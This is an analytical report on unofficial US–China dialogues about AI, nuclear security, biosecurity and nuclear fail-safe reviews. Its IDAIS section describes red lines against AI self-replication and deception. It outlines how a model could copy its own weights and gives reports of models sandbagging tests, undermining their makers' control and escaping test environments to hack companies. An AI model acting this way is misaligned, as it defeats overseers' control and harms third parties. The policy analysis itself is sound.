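Some older nuclear organisations have added AI to their talks on nuclear weapons, nuclear material and dangerous biology. The clearest cases are CACDA and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. Neither is known to have started a US–China dialogue devoted to AI. Pacific Forum, CFISS and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences seem to have done even less on AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, works on both nuclear weapons and AI, but it has no documented AI dialogue with a Chinese partner.

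### CACDA's early paper on AI

CACDA was founded in August 2001 and calls itself a non-governmental organisation, though it is affiliated with China's Foreign Ministry. Besides co-hosting the Pacific Forum series, it helped publish a 2012 study of the long-term US–China relationship. Santoro recommends the study as a model because such joint work pushes experts to look for solutions.

The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) had AI on its agenda by July 2019, three months before the first Brookings–Tsinghua round, for a workshop that the UN's disarmament office organised with two American institutes, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center. CACDA's discussion paper for the workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), is mostly a survey. It predicts "flash wars" in which autonomous systems fight each other too fast for humans to take part. CACDA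 also doubted that the major powers, given their poor relations, could agree to control algorithms as Washington and Moscow had agreed to control arms. It suggested confidence-building measures, self-restraint and discussion of possible scenarios instead.

The paper does not discuss how AI might affect nuclear command, which is surprising because CACDA had been involved in nuclear talks for fifteen years. CACDA took much of its general view of AI from Fu Ying, whom it cites repeatedly, and from six AI principles that her centre at Tsinghua had proposed. China's arms control specialists were thus already borrowing ideas from the people who were about to start the dialogue with Brookings.

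### From nuclear material to biology

CACDA's partnership with NTI began with nuclear security, a different problem from the one the Pacific Forum series addressed. Nuclear security means protecting nuclear material and facilities from thieves, smugglers and saboteurs, and has little to do with deterrence or the size of arsenals. Since 2018, the two organisations have held several Track II talks on it with China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center.

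These talks grew out of official cooperation, which Simon Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, describes in NTI's *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving*. At a summit in 2010, China promised to build a training centre for people who guard nuclear material, and in January 2011 Presidents Obama and Hu agreed that the two countries would build it together. The centre opened in Beijing in 2016 and teaches staff from across the region to detect intruders, respond to attacks and stop smuggling. Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down, and NTI now uses the unofficial talks to keep the experts in contact. By contrast, the organisers of the Pacific Forum series had hoped that unofficial talks would lead to official ones.

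By April 2024 NTI and CACDA were also discussing biology. More than 20 experts from universities, companies and non-governmental organisations met online to define key terms and compare ways of governing research that could be misused. NTI did not mention AI in its notice of the meeting, though experts talking about new biotechnology may well have discussed it.

After the next documented meeting, in Beijing in November 2025, the organisers issued seven recommendations, which they published in February 2026 as the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*. Two of the seven deal with AI. One calls for joint international assessments of new biological risks, including those that arise where AI and the life sciences overlap. The other calls for investment in technical safeguards against the misuse of AI tools for biology.

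The statement's most concrete recommendation is that governments require companies that sell custom-made DNA to laboratories to screen both orders and customers. This would also limit the harm from AI, since a terrorist with a design from an AI system would still need someone to make the material. But the statement adds that the rules should be "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", which leaves each government considerable discretion. The two organisations also oppose ever creating "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural ones. The only deliberate misusers of biology the statement identifies are non-state actors, and it never mentions state weapons programmes, which probably made it easier to sign.

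The partnership could expand because the organisers already knew each other. Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary-general, spoke at the April 2024 meeting, signed the biosecurity statement and gave opening remarks at the nuclear security meeting in July 2026. NTI sent the head of the relevant programme, Jaime Yassif for biology and Scott Roecker for nuclear materials. Both organisations took part in both dialogues, as did Dai, but continuity was weaker on the American side because different NTI programmes ran the two dialogues. NTI has not explained how the biological talks began, so they may have started with Yassif's own contacts.

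### AI at the nuclear training centre

For the July 2026 meeting, NTI, CACDA and the Chinese state centre returned to the building that the two governments had opened ten years earlier. They called the meeting "Adapting Nuclear Security Frameworks to an Era of Rapid Technological Change", and its three themes were AI, new types of reactor and international rules, according to NTI (2026).

Participants thought AI could test a site's defences against more realistic threats, help detect intruders, and keep better track of nuclear material, particularly in transit. They also worried about AI-driven cyberattacks, machine errors, and staff relying so heavily on a model that they stop using their own judgement. According to Thorpe, they agreed that humans must stay in the loop at all stages of AI deployment and decision-making in nuclear facilities. They also wanted the International Atomic Energy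 Agency to have the money and authority to govern AI in nuclear security.

The phrase "in the loop" is familiar from American nuclear weapons policy, but the participants applied it to every decision involving AI in a nuclear plant. This may be too broad, because taken literally it would forbid a system that recognises an intruder and locks a door by itself, even though waiting for a guard's approval might take too long.

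Agreement was probably easier here than in talks about weapons. China and the United States have the two largest fleets of civilian reactors, so both want to keep intruders out. Discussing cameras and accounting software also reveals nothing about how many warheads either country has.

### The fail-safe delegations

NTI holds its talks on the safety of nuclear weapons themselves with a different Chinese partner, the Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank. The two organisations and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) have held three rounds in Beijing on "fail-safe", the safeguards that prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards regularly. A government might ask retired weapons scientists, officers and defence officials to look for weaknesses in its weapons, procedures and command systems. The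 United States has done this twice, in 1990–92 and 2022–24.

The proposal avoids the old deadlock over transparency. According to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), a summary of the first round in October 2024, participants agreed that a review needs no treaty, negotiation or foreign inspection, does not concern numbers of weapons, and can stay secret. China could therefore conduct one without telling anyone how many warheads it has. But outsiders would not know whether the review had changed anything. Even the American example is hard to study, because most recommendations from the 1990–92 review remain classified.

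The participants still raised no first use, an older point of deadlock. They listed it among the steps that a fail-safe review might consider, alongside ways to destroy a missile after launch and checks on the reliability of personnel. Each country could at least discuss no first use in a review it conducts alone, without Washington having to answer Beijing.

As in the earlier talks, the participants had to work on translation. "Fail-safe" has no obvious Chinese equivalent, so they compared four candidates. One of them, 核武器事故后果管理, means managing the consequences of nuclear weapons accidents, which happens after safeguards have failed. Two others use the word 失控, "loss of control", which is also the usual Chinese term for AI that escapes human control. The participants thought a definition based on Chinese military language would be more precise than an academic one, and easier for political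 and military leaders to understand. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had reached a similar conclusion and relied on official sources for their glossaries, but NTI does not mention those glossaries as a model.

AI had a small part in the first round. Participants argued that AI, cyber threats and new weapons could together leave leaders less time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that this made reviews more urgent. In the second round, a year later, they discussed emerging technologies in more depth. NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) reports that they proposed further work on how AI, cyber and space systems could make nuclear systems vulnerable. They also wanted to raise the talks to Track 1.5. The Americans were invited to an arms control forum that China's defence ministry planned to host in Changsha in 2026.

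Participants definitely discussed AI in the third round, on 9 and 10 November 2026. According to NTI, they compared views on how AI might create new risks around nuclear weapons and how fail-safe practices could adapt. They also worked on a set of principles for the reviews. NTI does not report what the two sides thought about AI, or whether they agreed. It describes the Chinese participants as experts and former officials, whereas the first two rounds had included serving officials. The talks may therefore have moved further from Track 1.5, although the short announcement may have left some participants out.

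Christine Wormuth, NTI's president, led the American team, which included Rebecca Hersman of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and Paul Dean, who now runs NTI's nuclear policy programme. He is apparently the same Paul Dean who, as a State Department official in May 2024, asked China to promise human control over nuclear weapons. If so, he had moved from making an official request about AI to unofficial talks where he could discuss its practical side.

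Fail-safe reviews could also address a weakness in the Lima statement, which leaves governments free to use AI in the warnings and advice that reach a leader. Much like the examination Sun Chenghao has proposed, a review could look at where a warning system uses AI, how often it is wrong, and who checks it. But there is no sign yet that Beijing has agreed to conduct one.

| Date | Subject of the talks | Chinese partner | Role of AI, according to NTI |
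|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Biosecurity | CACDA | Not mentioned |
| October 2024 | Fail-safe | Grandview | A reason why reviews are urgent |
| October 2025 | Fail-safe | Grandview | A proposed topic, along with cyber and space systems |
| November 2025 | Biosecurity | CACDA | Part of the joint statement |
| July 2026 | Nuclear security | CACDA and the state centre | One of three themes |
| November 2026 | Fail-safe | Grandview | Discussed as a source of new nuclear risks |

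AI became more prominent in all these talks within about two and a half years, though none of them became an AI dialogue. NTI's newest Chinese partnership is also about nuclear matters. In March 2026 it began a two-year project with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which NTI describes as examining how the two countries misread and react to each other. Lu Chuanying, from the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, works at the same institute, but NTI does not name him as part of the project. In April NTI held a private meeting for 25 experts and officials, where the Chinese scholar Jiang Tianjiao spoke about obstacles to dialogue on both nuclear weapons and AI. NTI was at least treating the two subjects together, though the meeting was more an event about dialogue than a dialogue itself.

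Grandview has also brought AI into a separate set of nuclear talks, which does not involve NTI. In December 2025 it held the third round of a dialogue on strategic security with Inter Mediate, a British mediation organisation. The agenda included nuclear deterrence, crisis prevention and the effect of AI on nuclear security, according to CUSEF (2025), a foundation that supported the meeting.

### Organisations that kept mainly to nuclear questions

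Pacific Forum has the longest record in these talks but no documented AI dialogue with a Chinese partner. After the pandemic, the unofficial discussions covered broader security and energy issues, and only the Shanghai meeting dealt with nuclear weapons in detail, according to The Express Tribune. In January 2026 Santoro discussed Pacific Forum's dialogue at a roundtable in Japan. JIIA's summary, *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026), covers arms control, risk reduction and transparency but does not mention AI. The two sides still disagreed about where to start. The American side wanted to discuss whether China's declared policy was consistent with its new weapons, while the Chinese side wanted to address structural problems in the relationship before discussing arms control.

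Santoro may have kept the agenda narrow on purpose. In 2022 he argued that unofficial talks should concentrate on the big nuclear questions and lead to official talks as soon as possible. He mentioned new technology mainly as something that could complicate a crisis. A separate dialogue on AI would not have helped that plan much.

CFISS has a similar record. It hosted the seventh round of the Pacific Forum series in January 2013. Pacific Forum CSIS's *The Seventh China-US Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2013) lists the weapons scientist Hu Side and a senior colonel from the PLA's Academy of Military Science among the Chinese participants. CFISS now holds a yearly security dialogue with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The fifteenth meeting, in Guizhou in October 2025, covered Taiwan, the South China Sea, military relations and cybersecurity. The National Committee's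 *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials* does not list AI as a topic, though it could have come up under cybersecurity. The National Committee already discussed AI in its separate dialogue on the digital economy. There is no documented AI dialogue convened by CFISS.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which is separate from the National Academies, met Chinese experts in July 2025 through a project on arms control. Its partners were the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and a Harvard project on nuclear policy. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach 2026) describes a discussion much like those in the Pacific Forum series. Chinese participants worried about Golden Dome, a proposed American missile defence system with interceptors in space. They also said China no longer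 considered its arsenal large enough even for minimum deterrence. This was a franker account of the build-up than the Americans had heard in Shanghai a year earlier.

New technology appears only in the last of four suggestions for future work, where participants propose talks on the responsible use of technologies that affect strategic stability. The Academy has no documented AI dialogue with Chinese partners. Peach cites the Lima statement, which the two governments had classed as an AI matter, as an example of what a non-binding agreement can do. The statement was therefore already useful to people arguing for nuclear risk reduction.

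The Institute for Security and Technology has gone furthest in combining nuclear and AI work. It studies AI in nuclear command and control, runs a project on crisis communications, and has several programmes on the risks of advanced AI. In *Before the first AI crisis*, three of its experts, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), responded to the announcement of the incident channel by urging Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking". However, the institute has no documented AI dialogue of its own with Chinese experts.

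The graduate institute in Monterey that hosted an arms control conference with Chinese participants until 2016 is a stronger example of an organisation moving from nuclear talks to AI talks. In December 2025 its James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies helped organise a Track II meeting in Vienna on AI and nuclear energy, described in GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026). The experts suggested guidelines for using AI to design and run nuclear facilities. They also saw room for talks on keeping non-state groups from using AI to obtain restricted nuclear technology. According to GCSP, they thought the two countries were most likely to cooperate on technical issues and on preventing incidents. The CACDA–NTI talks are consistent with that view. So far, nuclear organisations have made more visible progress on AI in laboratories and power plants than on AI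 in weapons.

### What an official affiliation changes

Because CACDA is close to the Foreign Ministry and CFISS to the PLA, their participants have less freedom to improvise. Santoro recalls that in the first few rounds of the Pacific Forum series the Chinese side mainly delivered prepared talking points. Participants from these bodies have good reason to be careful, because the Americans may mistake a private remark for a message from the ministry, and the ministry may ask why they made it. Even so, Chinese experts disagreed in front of the Americans about no first use.

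The nuclear security meeting in July 2026 showed the difference between the two sides. Both delegations insisted that nuclear facilities should never be targets of military strikes. The United States had bombed nuclear sites in Iran a year earlier, so the American experts were in effect criticising their own country's policy. The Chinese experts were repeating a view Chinese participants had already expressed in the American Academy's talks. CACDA seems very unlikely to contradict Beijing publicly in the same way.

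A body's public commitments also reveal more about official opinion when it is affiliated with the government. CACDA's secretary-general probably would not have signed the biosecurity statement if the Foreign Ministry had seriously objected to it. The Americans could infer less from a university professor's signature.

People also move between CACDA and the ministry. Li Chijiang, once CACDA's representative at Livermore, was a deputy director-general of the ministry's arms control department by the A Coruña summit, according to Geopolitechs. An American who explains something to a CACDA representative may therefore be explaining it to a future official. CFISS has similar links with the armed forces. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015) says it was founded by officers who were retired or on leave.

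These connections help American participants meet Chinese officials. After the CFISS dialogue in Guizhou, the Americans went to Beijing and met Ma Zhaoxu, the executive vice foreign minister, a deputy head of the Communist Party's International Department, and representatives of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences.

An organisation can also get such meetings without an official affiliation. NTI names no ministry behind Grandview, but APLN's *Pathways to Facilitate Global Fail-Safe* records that Grandview's president accompanied the fail-safe delegation to the Foreign Ministry and the International Department in October 2025. The delegation's members may have mattered as much as their host. According to NTI, they included James Ellis, a retired admiral who had commanded American nuclear forces, and Madelyn Creedon, a former senior official at the agency responsible for American warheads.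 Neither NTI nor APLN reports that the meetings changed anyone's mind.

### Who speaks for China on AI

On military AI, the Chinese government speaks largely through its arms control diplomats. In A Coruña, for example, Li Chijiang presented the government's concept of "human-centered" military AI. The government's November 2025 white paper on arms control was the first to include a chapter on new fields such as outer space, cyberspace and AI. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, takes this as a sign that China will be more active in arms control. The chapter shows that Beijing treats military AI as an arms control subject, which should suit CACDA.

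In unofficial talks with Americans about AI, however, Tsinghua CISS has been much more prominent than CACDA. CACDA has discussed AI with NTI only in connection with biology and nuclear security. The arms control experts Li Bin and Wu Riqiang did join Tsinghua CISS to meet the fail-safe delegation on the last day of its 2025 visit, but they discussed non-proliferation, disarmament and regional security, and APLN does not describe the meeting as part of the AI dialogue.

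CACDA's affiliation may even be a disadvantage when the subject is AI in general. The Foreign Ministry can announce an official AI dialogue, as it did after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). But an association of arms control specialists has no special authority on how Chinese companies train their models or how regulators test them. On these subjects, Americans need to talk to the people who build and regulate AI, few of whom have any reason to belong to an arms control association.

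## Dialogues started by AI scientists and companies

In 2023 people who study and build AI began holding their own unofficial talks with Chinese counterparts, apparently without help from anyone in the nuclear dialogues. If computer scientists with no nuclear background also argued about definitions and proposed limits that are hard to verify, then the same features in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are weaker evidence that its working methods came from nuclear talks.

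### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) on 31 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. They were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu and the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. So has Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the dialogues' statements from the second meeting onwards.

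IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* documents four meetings, each of which ended in a joint statement.

| Meeting | Main subject of the statement | Signatories from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | The case for global action on AI safety | None from a developer of large models |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines | Zhipu AI, ByteDance, RealAI |
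| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness and proof of safety | Zhipu AI, Anthropic |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their makers | Anthropic, StepFun, RealAI |

The signatories may have taken up these affiliations after they signed, and their signatures did not bind their employers. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek signed any of the four. A fifth meeting took place in London, according to Yaqi Li's prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026).

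The best-known nuclear veterans, such as Brad Roberts, David Santoro, Li Bin and Yao Yunzhu, did not sign the statements. The president of the Carnegie Endowment, which has a large nuclear programme, signed in Venice, but he is a former California judge with no evident record in nuclear talks. The connections to other AI dialogues are closer. Fu Ying, who co-founded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, signed three of the four statements, and the Berggruen Institute, which partly funds that dialogue, helped host the Venice meeting.

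The scientists may have learned some methods of unofficial diplomacy from a written guide. Fynn Heide helped develop the first meeting and then co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* by FAR.AI, a research organisation that housed the forum until late 2024. He also co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers dated the same day as the Ditchley Park meeting. The guide draws on comparable past events and on writing about Track II diplomacy. That writing covers many kinds of conflict, so it would be a stretch to call this carry-over from nuclear talks.

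### What a ban on self-replication would forbid

The Beijing statement is the most specific of the four about what AI must not do. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists propose that no AI system should copy or improve itself on its own, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers and regulators about any of this. The signatories call on developers and governments to keep AI within these lines but make no promises themselves.

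The first red line rules out any system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of numbers produced by training. To copy itself, a system would have to obtain this file and find a computer with enough suitable chips, perhaps by renting or breaking into one. It would then install the file there and start the copy.

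Because the wording is about ability, a system that could do all this but had never tried would already be over the line. Ability depends partly on the system's surroundings. A company can keep a skilled system from getting at its own weights, but not after publishing them for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. The only safeguards left would be the system's lack of skill or a lack of computers for it to run on.

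The ban also covers the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities", but this part is much harder to apply. If an AI system writes most of the code for its successor and an engineer approves each change, the company has arguably kept to the wording, because the engineer has given her approval and some assistance. This is so even if she no longer understands what she is approving. The Chinese definition of meaningful human control has the same weakness.

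The line on cyberattacks already matters in practice. In the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, mentioned AI agents that had escaped their test environment to hack other companies. Whether the agents crossed the line depends on the meaning of "serious financial losses", which the scientists did not define.

### How anyone could check

Testers could check for self-replication by dividing the task into steps. They might put a system in a sealed network with a dummy copy of its weights and a few poorly secured machines, tell it to copy itself, and record which steps it completed and how much help it needed. Completing all but one of the steps would be a clear warning.

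The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, proposes a system based on warnings of this kind. Nathan Gardels reprints its recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Regulators would set "early-warning thresholds", capability levels that suggest a model may be close to a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, developers would have to submit a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the design makes harm unlikely, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training. Once the model was in use, automatic checks would shut it down if it operated outside the conditions the safety case assumed.

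The scientists wanted a safety case because testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, and a deceptive system that recognises a test might fail it on purpose. The fifth red line protects the tests for the other four by forbidding a system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross them. By July 2025 the signatories in Shanghai believed that some systems already "demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". If they are right, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it was when they proposed the red lines.

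Checking another country's AI is harder still, and the Beijing statement proposes an indirect method. Each government would register powerful models and large training runs at home. International auditors would then assess the country's regulations, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. In Venice the scientists went further and called for research into how states could check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. They suggested independent audits, software that records what was done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. These methods would have to protect secrets, because an inspector with free access to a rival's model might learn how to build it.

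This is far more than the security dialogues have published about verification. But neither statement gives a number for any threshold, and the request for research funding shows that the methods were not ready. The signatories wanted the funds to grow to a third of all spending on AI research and development, but did not explain how they chose that share.

### The company meetings of 2023

The talks that most directly involved AI companies left the smallest public record. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese institutions in Geneva. A March 2024 press report, reposted by Today in the Markets, probably refers to these meetings when it mentions that leading AI companies had met Chinese experts "behind closed doors in recent months". The participants issued no joint statement like those from IDAIS, so outsiders cannot judge how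 technical the talks were or whether anyone changed their mind.

There were good reasons for discretion. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, note that developers may worry about employees revealing how capable a company's internal systems are. They distinguish this danger from that of spreading knowledge about how to build such systems. Sharing safety methods can spread that knowledge. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers, for example, makes it easier to steer and therefore safer, but also more useful to a rival's armed forces.

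Guest and Williams recommend subjects that carry less of this risk, such as lessons from outside testing, red lines, and ways to detect abnormal behavior in a system. Experts could discuss these in some depth without describing their best models. The nuclear scientists had a similar problem in the 1990s, when exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in accusations of espionage.

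### The digital economy dialogue

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations came to AI through trade and technology. It and its partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund, held the eighth round of their dialogue in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led an American delegation of eight. The others included investors, an insurance executive, technology policy specialists and a representative of an industry association. The Chinese delegation included the head of the semiconductor industry association's secretariat, several professors, and Xiao Qian from the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. No one listed in either delegation came from a frontier AI company.

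The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) records participants' recommendation that neither country carry out cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. This is a bold proposal, and past experience is discouraging. In 2015 Xi promised in Washington that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A ban on attacks would not depend on intent in the same way, but the victim would still have to prove who was responsible.

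Participants also made a more modest recommendation: they thought the two countries could make their methods for testing AI models "interoperable" without adopting uniform standards. An American laboratory could then repeat a Chinese test and understand the result, while each government would still decide which results were acceptable. That seems achievable, and it would be useful even if the governments never agreed on a limit.

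The delegations also had trouble with terminology. The Chinese word 安全 can mean both "safety" and "security", and participants found that it did not quite match American ideas of AI security. The same problem had occupied nuclear experts for years, but the economists, lawyers and technology specialists in this group did not need their help to notice it.

The only organisational connection to the older talks is the National Committee, which also hosts a separate security dialogue with CFISS. The two dialogues have different Chinese partners and agendas, so their shared American host is weak evidence that anything carried over from one to the other.

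### How many dialogues there are

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety, has tried to count the unofficial talks between China and Western countries. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, published on 14 May 2024, it found eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues focused on AI since 2022. Only two dealt mainly with the safety of the most advanced systems. By comparison, there were more than 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects between the United States and China alone. Participants in the AI dialogues were mostly foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists, company representatives or specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

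In September 2026 Kimmel cited a Concordia AI count of 12 Track II dialogues. This is higher than the first count, but the two may not be comparable, because the first included Track 1.5 talks and Kimmel does not explain which dialogues the second covers.

Neither figure is broken down by host, so there is no published count of AI dialogues run by nuclear organisations. Among the US–China talks devoted to AI whose organisers are public, only the December 2025 meeting in Vienna on AI and nuclear energy clearly had a host with a record in nuclear talks with China, the institute in Monterey. Foreign policy and military experts predominated in 2024, which shows that the AI talks drew on the security world in general, a much larger group than the small one that discussed nuclear weapons in Beijing and Hawaii.

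### The appeal to Pugwash

Even the scientists looked to the Cold War for a model. The Beijing statement says that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and calls on humanity to coordinate again. The Venice statement refers to the trusted verification methods that have let rival states make agreements. Guest and Williams suggest discussing institutions like the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, as ways to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

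Gardels explicitly compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which helped to host the meeting he was praising. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn the world about nuclear weapons, and a small group of them met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Gardels credits the conferences that followed with influencing several arms control treaties, including the partial ban on nuclear tests and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The conferences received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels sees IDAIS as a similar effort by "disinterested scientists" to restrain those who profit from their discoveries.

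IDAIS resembles Pugwash in using scientists' prestige to draw attention to public warnings. But some of its signatories have a stake in the outcome. Zhang Peng, the founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed in Beijing, and he had a commercial reason to care which systems governments restricted. His presence may have made the statement more practical, since he would have to follow the rules, but it also makes the scientists look less neutral. The analogy is weaker on enforcement too, because governments owned the nuclear weapons and could agree to limit them, whereas private companies build most advanced AI.

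Like Meserole and Edelman, Gardels and the Beijing statement draw on the history of American and Soviet talks. Neither mentions the National Academies committee's meetings with Chinese weapons scientists, which were a closer precedent. At most, then, the AI scientists inherited an idea of what scientists can do, without the people or organisations from the nuclear talks with China.

### Technical depth

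In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (June 2024), Xu Yanzi and Sun Chenghao complained about the lack of technical experts. Sun works at Tsinghua CISS, so he was partly criticising the kind of dialogue his own centre runs. They argue that diplomats and officers tend to focus on geopolitics, while scientists can work on practical problems such as safety benchmarks and testing procedures. They also expect scientists to be less alarmist about existential risks, but IDAIS scientists warned in Beijing of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

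IDAIS has published more than the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on how to test an advanced model, but its statements contain little about what happens when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong aircraft. Jack Shanahan's group worked through this kind of case, and its plans for testing and accident investigation were also technical. The two kinds of dialogue now overlap more because the Brookings–Tsinghua teams also discuss loss of control.

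### Access to governments

The scientists had surprisingly good access in China. On the second day of the Beijing meeting they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This account comes from a group close to the organisers, and expressing enthusiasm commits officials to little. The scientists met senior Chinese officials again after the Shanghai meeting. IDAIS describes no similar meetings with American officials, though in Venice the scientists discussed their proposals with a group of policymakers and a former president of Ireland.

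IDAIS probably did not put red lines on the Chinese agenda. Concordia AI reports that Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024, two months before the Beijing meeting, about red lines that AI must not cross. A Chinese national standard finalised that February mentions deception, self-replication, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons as long-term risks, though it contains no concrete measures against them. Four of the five red lines were therefore already familiar to Chinese officials. The scientists may have given them more authority, or they may have chosen lines they knew Beijing would like.

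The China Focus essay attributes the dialogues' weak effect on policy partly to money and careers. In the United States, private foundations that care about AI safety pay for the dialogues, while other think tanks, closer to the defence world, brief Congress. Chinese institutions have better access to their government, but this makes Western researchers wonder whether they are hearing independent analysis or an official line. The security dialogues raise the same doubt, though their American participants can reach the US government more easily, because a former Pentagon official like Kahl can call his old colleagues.

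Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of official talks with China, and six participants in Track II work on AI safety, to rate twelve subjects for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. They probably included nuclear risk because of the Lima statement. The Track II group was more hopeful about almost everything. Kimmel found most of his respondents through his own contacts, so the poll is weak evidence.

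Chinese officials may also be hard to persuade about the scientists' main concern, losing control of AI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, judges that Chinese regulators still care mostly about controlling information and content. It expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and gives cooperation against criminals and terrorists a better chance.

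### The firms that build the systems

AI companies have rarely taken part in either kind of dialogue, especially the security dialogues. Among the named Brookings–Tsinghua participants, the closest to a company representative is Meserole, who now runs an industry body. IDAIS has had a few signatories from AI companies, and an international exchange that Singapore organised in May 2026 included an employee of the Chinese technology company Huawei, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Only the Geneva meetings brought several leading Western developers together with Chinese experts, who came from universities and other institutions.

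Experts have repeatedly proposed ways to fix this. The National Committee's delegations wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control over AI, shielded from disputes between the two governments. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that international industry groups admit Chinese companies or hold separate talks with them, particularly on ways to trace where AI-generated content comes from.

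Unlike retired generals or professors, companies can change how they train and release a model without waiting for a treaty. The nuclear talks had no equivalent participants, since a weapons scientist persuaded by the discussions still needed his government to act. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, and an American company that makes a private arrangement with a Chinese rival could face trouble at home. Companies would probably need at least tacit permission from both governments before they could agree on much.

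## The official AI talks of 2024 and 2026

The American and Chinese governments have held talks on AI much less often than the unofficial groups have. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and did not formally discuss AI again until September 2026, when they added the subject to their trade talks. The 2026 talks produced the incident channel, which resembles a nuclear hotline, but economic officials negotiated it.

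### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva meeting grew out of Biden and Xi's summit at Woodside the previous November. Mid-level officials from both countries met on 14 May, and neither government expected concrete results, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), an RSIS commentary by Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore. Harjani still thought the talks were worthwhile because relations were tense and the meeting set a precedent.

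The officials met to discuss the risks of AI, but China, by its own account, also took a "stern stance" on American restrictions in the field. Harjani takes these to be the export controls that limit China's access to advanced AI technology. Washington was reportedly considering extending those controls to software. The officials apparently did not take up Paul Dean's recent request for a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

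Ryan Hass, who speaks for the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, later called the meeting "shambolic". He told Brookings' podcast in July 2026 that the diplomats had not prepared it properly, so the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and what they might achieve. Hass was outside government in 2024, so his account is probably second-hand. But he had helped run a state visit by Xi and knows what preparation involves. The Chinese complaint about export controls also fits his description.

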